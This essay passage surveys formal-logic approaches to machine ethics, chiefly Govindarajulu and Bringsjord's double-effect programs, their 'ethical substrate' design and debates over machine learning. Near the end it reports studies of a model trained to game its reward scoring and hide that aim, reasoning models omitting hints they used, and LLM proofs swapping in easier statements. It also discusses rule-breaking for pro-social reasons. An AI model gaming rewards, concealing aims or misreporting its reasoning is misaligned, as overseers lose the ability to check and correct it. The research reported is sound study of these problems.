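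Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that both systems are extensional, so they risk contradictions like the one about Moe and the knife when they represent beliefs and intentions. They add that Pereira and Saptawijaya's logic is propositional and not expressive enough. These are good reasons to prefer the DCEC when agents reason about one another's beliefs, but the trolley tests do not show this advantage because they involve one agent with a simple intention. The basic version of the means test even assumes that everything has only one name, which rules out the knife contradiction because it depends on the killer having two names.

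Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) built another alternative, HERA, a software library that lets a robot assess a situation by the doctrine of double effect, utilitarianism or a third principle. It uses causal models and can handle uncertainty about moral values. The group's robot IMMANUEL uses it to explain decisions to people. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had contrasted their work with Martin Mose Bentzen's earlier formal version of the doctrine, partly because his had no implementation, and HERA removes that difference. No one has compared these systems with the lab's on a shared set of dilemmas.

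### Self-sacrifice

Standard double effect does not distinguish sacrificing oneself from sacrificing someone else. An agent who jumps in front of the trolley to stop it uses harm as a means, just as one who pushes P3 does, yet most people admire the first and condemn the second. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a version that makes an exception to the fourth condition when the agent knows that the harm used as a means falls only on itself. The agent must also believe, when it acts, that the act is not forbidden and does enough good.

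The lab's list of requirements includes beliefs about oneself as oneself because of this exception. A robot that sacrifices unit 7 without realising that it is unit 7 harms only itself, but it was willing to sacrifice what it believed was another machine.

The problem of closeness arises again here, because the agent is still forbidden to intend any bad effect. The jumper passes only by intending to stop the trolley without intending to die. The first two conditions also depend on belief, so a robot with badly mistaken beliefs could comply.

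### Learning virtues from exemplars

Virtue ethics judges acts by the character of a good person, so it offers no ready-made rule to formalise. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, start from Linda Zagzebski's theory that people learn what virtue is by admiring particular individuals and studying them. Their learning agent does this in four steps:

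1. It admires another agent's act if it believes that the act has positive total utility and no bad effects. A further condition sets how readily the learner reacts emotionally.
2. Once it has admired someone a set number of times, that person becomes an exemplar.
3. It watches the exemplar for a kind of act that the exemplar chooses in a large share of situations, even though alternatives are available. This is a trait.
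4. It generalises from those situations by replacing whatever differs between them with a variable.

In the paper's example, an honest seller says "broken" when an item is broken and "unbroken" when it is not. The learner replaces both words with x and acquires the trait "when x holds, say x".

The example shows how easily this method overgeneralises. Nothing limits x to the condition of goods for sale, so a learner with this trait would announce anything true, including a customer's secrets. The definition of admiration is also odd for a theory built on saints and heroes, because an act with any bad effect cannot earn admiration. This excludes the agent who jumps in front of the trolley. Govindarajulu and colleagues call the formalisation embryonic. They leave open where the utilities come from and note the lack of realistic case studies. "Towards the Engineering of Virtuous Machines" (2019)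 develops the same approach.

### Akrasia

The 2014 paper on akratic robots draws on Augustine's account of wrongdoing to formalise a failure to follow a principle. The agent believes that it ought to do one thing but wants to do another, and knows that it cannot do both. It gives in to the desire and later believes that it should have done its duty. The definition needs separate operators for belief, desire and obligation, as well as times, because the regret has to come after the act. It illustrates well what the DCEC can express, but the robots' demonstration in Chicago was a staged example that did not measure how reliably the logic prevents such lapses.

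### Conflicting reports

The trolley programs start with an agreed description of the facts. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider an agent that has to apply double effect when its sources disagree. In their scenario, a NATO squad has to decide whether to destroy an old hospital where terrorists may be preparing an attack, but where there may also be civilians. The adjudicating agent receives reports from a high-altitude drone, two low-altitude drones (one of them faulty), and a radar that can see through walls.

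The adjudicator decides only whether the attack would do enough good. Bringsjord and colleagues treat the other conditions as settled in advance, on the grounds that blowing up a building is not generally forbidden and that prior knowledge can show whether the harm is a means. The adjudicator's beliefs have four levels of strength:

- At level 1, it believes that at least one other agent believes φ.
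- At level 2, it also finds believing φ more reasonable than withholding judgement.
- At level 3, it also finds believing φ more reasonable than believing the opposite.
- At level 4, it believes that every agent believes φ.

The high-altitude drone reports first. It detects nobody and, because it knows that it is built for such scans, concludes that the building is empty. The belief operator lets other reports contradict this conclusion without making the adjudicator's own beliefs inconsistent, because "the drone believes that the building is empty" can be true even if someone is inside.

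The comparison of reasonableness is less convincing. According to the explanation, a claim is more reasonable, other things being equal, if more agents believe it. But the formal definition requires only that for every agent on one side there is some agent on the other, and the same agent can be used each time. One drone that reports an empty building could therefore match three sensors that detect people. Counting the agents on each side would fix this but would still ignore how reliable each sensor is, so the adjudicator would need further premises to discount a faulty drone.

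The hospital case is a worked example, without real sensors, of how reports might arrive. In the same year, the lab applied the doctrine of double effect to another violent setting. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) includes a simulation in which an AI proves that the doctrine's conditions hold.

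## Why does Govindarajulu argue that safe AI needs formal logic, and do the arguments hold?

The double-effect programs show that formal logic can express an ethical principle and apply it to a small case. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord make the much stronger claim that powerful AI cannot be made ethical without formal logic. They defended it in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), written with Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin and Louise Dennis of the University of Manchester, who hold different views. The paper sets out three positions and then lists what all four researchers accept.

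### The PAID Problem and the Four Steps

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord start from what they call the PAID Problem, the claim that any agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous. They also endorse a stronger version, that such an agent could destroy humanity, and they don't think the agent would have to be superhuman to do so. The paper barely argues for either claim and refers readers to two forthcoming books.

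Taken literally, the first claim also covers well-behaved machines, so no method of building ethical machines could make it false. It makes more sense as a claim about machines without ethical constraints. The two also concede that nobody can really know whether a machine is autonomous until someone defines autonomy formally. They admit that this "borders on self-incrimination", because their own statement of the problem uses the word.

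Their solution has four steps:

1. Developers choose an ethical theory, such as a form of utilitarianism, and then a particular code that falls under it, such as the US laws of war. They write both in a cognitive calculus.
2. They automate the reasoning with ShadowProver and Spectra, the lab's theorem prover and planner.
3. They build this reasoning into the robot's operating system.
4. They install the result in a robot, whose actions are then always the conclusions of formal proofs or arguments.

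A simple program can check those proofs. Suppose the calculus has a rule that a human command creates an obligation. If the robot concludes that it ought to do α, the checker looks for a command to do α and compares the step with the rule.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine a freight yard whose robots follow the doctrine of double effect. One robot sees a runaway train heading for five other robots and diverts it to a track where it destroys only one. They believe engineers could build such a system today.

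The proof in this example starts from a statement such as "five robots are on the track", but a camera supplies only an image. Neural networks usually turn images into such statements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that it is difficult to build safeguards for self-driving cars and similar systems without using machine learning for perception. The formal guarantee therefore covers only the reasoning after perception, so a robot that miscounts can reach the wrong decision even when its proof is valid.

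Govindarajulu and Bringsjord have a different worry, that stronger unethical machines could overpower an ethical one. They suggest "guardian" AIs with superior power and intelligence, but leave the details for later. A mistake in the first step would do the most damage in a guardian.

### An ethical operating system

The third step comes from an earlier chapter, *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015), which opens with a story set in 2084. A healthcare company adds an "empathy" module to the robots that look after dying patients. One patient, who has leukaemia, will leave behind a six-year-old daughter with no one to support her. The robot comes across a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family, and the module selects the same plan for the robot.

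The chapter's remedy is an "ethical substrate", a layer of the operating system that sits between the robot's sensors and motors and all its higher-level software. Every plan has to pass through this layer, and so does every new module. A module may work in any way, including by neural network, but it must come with lists of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and with a record of what it knows. The substrate combines this information from all the modules and uses a theorem prover to look for contradictions. In the chapter's worked example, the statements are roughly these:

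1. The empathy module makes it obligatory to take care of the patient's needs.
2. Another module records that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any.
3. To take care of someone who needs money, the robot must give them money, so it must first have some.
4. The robot can get money only by selling drugs or by some legal activity.
5. Selling drugs is illegal, and the designers have forbidden illegal acts.

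Neither module produces a contradiction on its own, so checking them separately reveals no problem. SNARK finds the contradiction when it is given all the statements together.

In the proof, the obligation passes down the chain from caring for the patient to selling drugs. In the simple deontic logic that the chapter uses, an obligation passes from p to q only if "if p then q" is provable without any facts about the case. This chain depends on the patient's poverty, so the obligation does not pass. Relaxing the rule to allow known facts would make every true statement obligatory, because "if p then q" is true in this logic whenever q is true. The substrate would then report a contradiction as soon as anything forbidden had happened. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this logic problematic and use it only for illustration, so the fault is in the example more than in the design.

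A more serious problem is that the substrate relies on each module's description of itself. A neural network has no ready-made list of what it treats as forbidden, and a list written by its maker could be wrong.

The chapter puts the ethics in the operating system because people can easily remove software that sits above it. It compares such software to the speed limiters in cars, many of which owners can disable. Terrorists who stole a military robot would have a much stronger motive to do the same. This placement makes the ethics harder to remove, but thieves with the hardware and enough skill could replace the operating system as well.

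In 2015 the lab had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots, so its system for the Navy project fell short of this design. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord added that the substrate would need formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, and that very few people were trained to produce one.

### Is machine learning enough?

The position paper also contains an argument that nobody can automate ethics with machine learning alone:

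1. Every credible ethical theory, code or principle is declarative content: it consists of sentences that can be true or false and can serve as premises.
2. A principle applies to a case only through facts about that case, such as whether a killing was premeditated, and data about the past do not contain those facts.
3. Statistical machine learning cannot express declarative content.
4. Therefore it is "mathematically impossible" to automate machine ethics with machine learning alone, without formal logic.

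The first premise is plausible, since it is hard to see how anyone could convey the doctrine of double effect without sentences. The people around a robot would want to know what standard it follows, even if particularist philosophers are right that good moral judgement does not depend on general principles.

The second premise is true but does not count against machine learning. A trained network also receives the present case as input. A language model given a new witness statement, for example, has facts that were not in its training data.

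The argument depends mostly on the third premise, where "express" could mean storing principles as formulas and deriving conclusions by rules of proof. Neural networks don't normally do that, but the argument then needs a further premise, that a system must work this way to act on a principle, and the paper doesn't argue for it. People state and follow principles, and nobody has shown that their brains do so by formal proof. "Express" could also mean producing and applying the relevant sentences, which language models can do.

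Using fairness as an example, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that calling a learned system unfair is incoherent without a declarative definition of fairness. This is right, but the people who judge the system can have that definition without it being part of the system. In Govindarajulu's 2020 debiasing work, for example, the researchers had a definition of bias that was not in the network.

There is also no mathematical barrier to a neural network matching a theorem prover. A theorem prover with limits on input length and running time gives one answer to each of a finite number of questions, and a large enough neural network can reproduce all of those answers. Whether training would find that network is a practical question.

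The conclusion also equates declarative content with formal logic, although ordinary English is declarative too. Anthropic trained its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, then learns from the rewritten versions. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes that AI agents reason about an organisation's written rules before they act, and argues that language models can do this without translating the rules into logic.

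Tests give this some support. In *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (2025), Neuman, Coleman and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to seven language models from 2023 and 2024, which are far behind those of late 2026. The models generally agreed on what to do but varied in how rigorously they explained it, and they did better when prompted to reason step by step. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models mostly follow valid patterns of inference about obligation and permission, but are inconsistent on some types of problem. The models' explanations may also be misleading. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models may describe themselves in socially desirable ways, and that ethical tests have no agreed set of correct answers.

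The impossibility claim fails because learned systems can already state ethical principles and apply them. There is still a weaker argument for logic, which matters most where a mistake could kill someone. A formal proof contains every step of the reasoning, while a language model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer.

### Can a machine learn a principle?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord separately claim that a computer cannot genuinely learn an ethical principle. They rely on earlier work with Shreya Banerjee and John Hummel about learning mathematical functions, such as the factorial. According to Information Age, the four hold that an agent has learned a function f only if it meets three conditions:

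- It understands the formal definition of f.
- It can produce f(x) for every natural number x.
- It can prove that those answers are correct.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu later described a similar standard for learning that a statement is true. The statement must be true, and the agent must believe it and have a justification that the agent can express and others can examine. They allow that neural networks may acquire know-how but do not count this as genuine learning.

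Under this very demanding definition, a child who multiplies correctly but cannot prove that the method works has not learned multiplication. Kim and Kang (2024), in *A Theory of Machine Learning*, propose a rival definition, in which a machine learns a function when it successfully computes it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "learn". For a robot that has to act well, successful computation seems to matter more than proof, although a proof gives people something to check.

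Current language models can arguably meet even the strict standard for simple functions. They can define the factorial, write a program for it and give a computer-checkable proof that the program is correct. No machine or student can write out infinitely many values, so a correct method has to be enough to meet the second condition. The conditions are harder to apply to ethics, because people disagree about the right answer in many cases.

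### Nallur's case for mixed reasoning

Nallur would give a machine several kinds of reasoning. People make some decisions quickly and others by slow reflection, depending on how much time they have to reduce their uncertainty, and Nallur thinks the same arrangement is worth trying in machines. Developers could also replace one technique when a better one appears, without rebuilding the rest of the system.

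A mixed system could also break rules for good reasons. Nallur cites research on "pro-social rule breaking", in which people break a rule to help someone affected by it. A machine that can set aside one principle can set aside all of them. Nallur accepts this in return for flexibility.

The machine would choose between principles by consulting the preferences of the people affected. Nallur's example is a telepresence robot in elder care, which has a camera so that relatives and carers can see and talk to an elderly person. A carer may want access while the patient is in the bedroom and wants privacy. Principles based on duty and on consequences may give different answers, so the robot would use whichever one the people involved prefer in such cases. This works well when they agree, but the carer and patient may not, and someone still has to decide whose preference counts for more.

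Nallur's main objection to the Four Steps is that they start with the choice of one ethical theory, whereas most real problems involve several principles. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord largely concede this. They say that the main ethical theories are inconsistent with one another, that they have no solution ready to recommend, and that they are studying Nallur's work. The inconsistency is a particular problem in classical logic, because a robot reasoning from two inconsistent theories could prove any statement.

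The two answer the objection about uncertainty by saying that reliable technology depends on the certainty of mathematics. That is a good reason to want reliable inference, but it does not help a robot that is unsure whether anyone is in the building.

### Dennis's case for validation

Dennis regards how much ethical reasoning to build into a machine as an engineering decision. In some settings, every decision may need the rigorous treatment that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose. In others, a small module with transparent rules could supervise a learned system, and sometimes learning alone may be enough. Whatever the design, someone has to test the claim that the system reasons ethically.

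This applies to theorem provers too, because people write their premises. Dennis gives the example of a smart home that follows the doctrine of double effect and has to turn on the lights for an evacuation at night. Lights use electricity, so if the designers have listed using resources as a harm, and the system treats every consequence of its action as intended, it will leave the lights off. To prevent this, the designers must specify either that the consumption is unintended or that it is harmless. Dennis also doubts that anyone has a philosophically satisfactory definition of what it means for a machine to intend something.

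Govindarajulu and Bringsjord agree that testing, consulting the people affected and monitoring after release are essential at present, but they hope that eventually only formally verified systems will be allowed to take actions with a serious ethical impact. Dennis's argument is stronger, because verification would not catch the mistake about the lights, where a correct proof would rest on a wrong premise.

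All four agreed that people must not hand over their moral responsibility to machines. They also agreed that developers can formalise enough ethics for many applications, and that most current systems whose decisions have an ethical impact should use formal methods. They disagreed about whether artificial moral agents already exist. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argued that they do, as a theorem that follows from their definitions of an agent, a moral agent and free will. Nallur and Dennis accepted the derivation but doubted that the definitions capture what most people mean.

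### Checking systems that do not use logic

In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord considered whether anyone can check from outside that an AI system complies with the doctrine of double effect, which matters because most AI systems will not be theorem provers. They describe two self-driving cars that must each hit either a dog or a person. Both hit the dog, but the second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the first car complies with the doctrine, although both behave identically here.

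Knowing what a system values isn't enough either, because it may not intend to pursue what it values. Most people would value winning a million dollars, but few intend to do it, because they know it is out of reach. The researchers therefore set a "gray box" requirement that a checker must be able to find out, at any moment, what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. Asking the system to state its intentions works only if it reports them accurately.

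A conventional planner nearly meets the requirement. Its goal is explicit, so its intention is known, and its designers can rank its actions ethically to show which are forbidden. The checker also needs a way to determine whether a harm is a means. In the 2017 sketch, effect e₁ is a means to effect e₂ if e₁ is a precondition of one action in the plan and a later action produces e₂.

This definition misses some obvious cases. Suppose a plan is to burn down a house and then claim the insurance. The fire is a precondition of the claim, but it does not count as a means because the claim produces the money with no later action. The definition also includes too much. If a robot knocks over a glass, sweeps up the pieces and then delivers medicine, the broken glass counts as a means to the delivery. A better test would follow the chain of preconditions that the good effect needs.

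Neural networks are much harder to check, though researchers have made some progress. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams found the aim, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the network's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed.

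A model's own account of its reasoning is less reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints in test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Researchers can therefore sometimes discover a network's aim, but they cannot yet meet the gray-box requirement of being able to read its intentions at any moment.

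### What formal methods can now verify

Logic can still test a learned system's behaviour. Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, combine obligation with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", so they can require a system to remain fair over time. They applied the method to COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, and to a system that predicts loan approvals. Using a theorem prover, they found that both systems violated some requirements about fairness and discrimination and met others.

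Neither system reasons in logic, and the method uses the possible-worlds account of obligation that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject. Formal logic can therefore be useful for safety without the Four Steps. But the result depends on which requirements are chosen. One requirement the paper gives as an example is that a system should not base decisions explicitly on gender. A system could meet this requirement and still disadvantage women by using other information that correlates with gender.

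Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding learned components with simpler, conventionally engineered guards, because engineers do not understand learned components well enough to trust them. They consider proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. Work on direct verification continues, and *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announced a talk by Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois on efficient methods for frontier models.

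The expert shortage that worried the lab in 2015 is becoming less of an obstacle because language models are getting better at writing the proofs. In the FAR.AI talk *Provably Safe AI*, the speaker reports a 68% success rate at proving that existing code meets its specification. The speaker also points out that checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people need to trust only a small checker, not the AI.

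These proofs show that code meets a specification, but the specification can still be wrong. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warns that a language model may replace a statement with an easier one and prove that instead. Translation into logic is a weak point more generally. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that having language models formalise problems improved their accuracy on logical tasks but reduced it on factual ones.

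People can readily agree on a specification for a software library, such as "this program never crashes with a memory error". The robot medic needs a specification of when it may cause severe pain, how much benefit would justify that pain and whose wishes count. A proof checker doesn't test whether the designers' answers to these questions are right.
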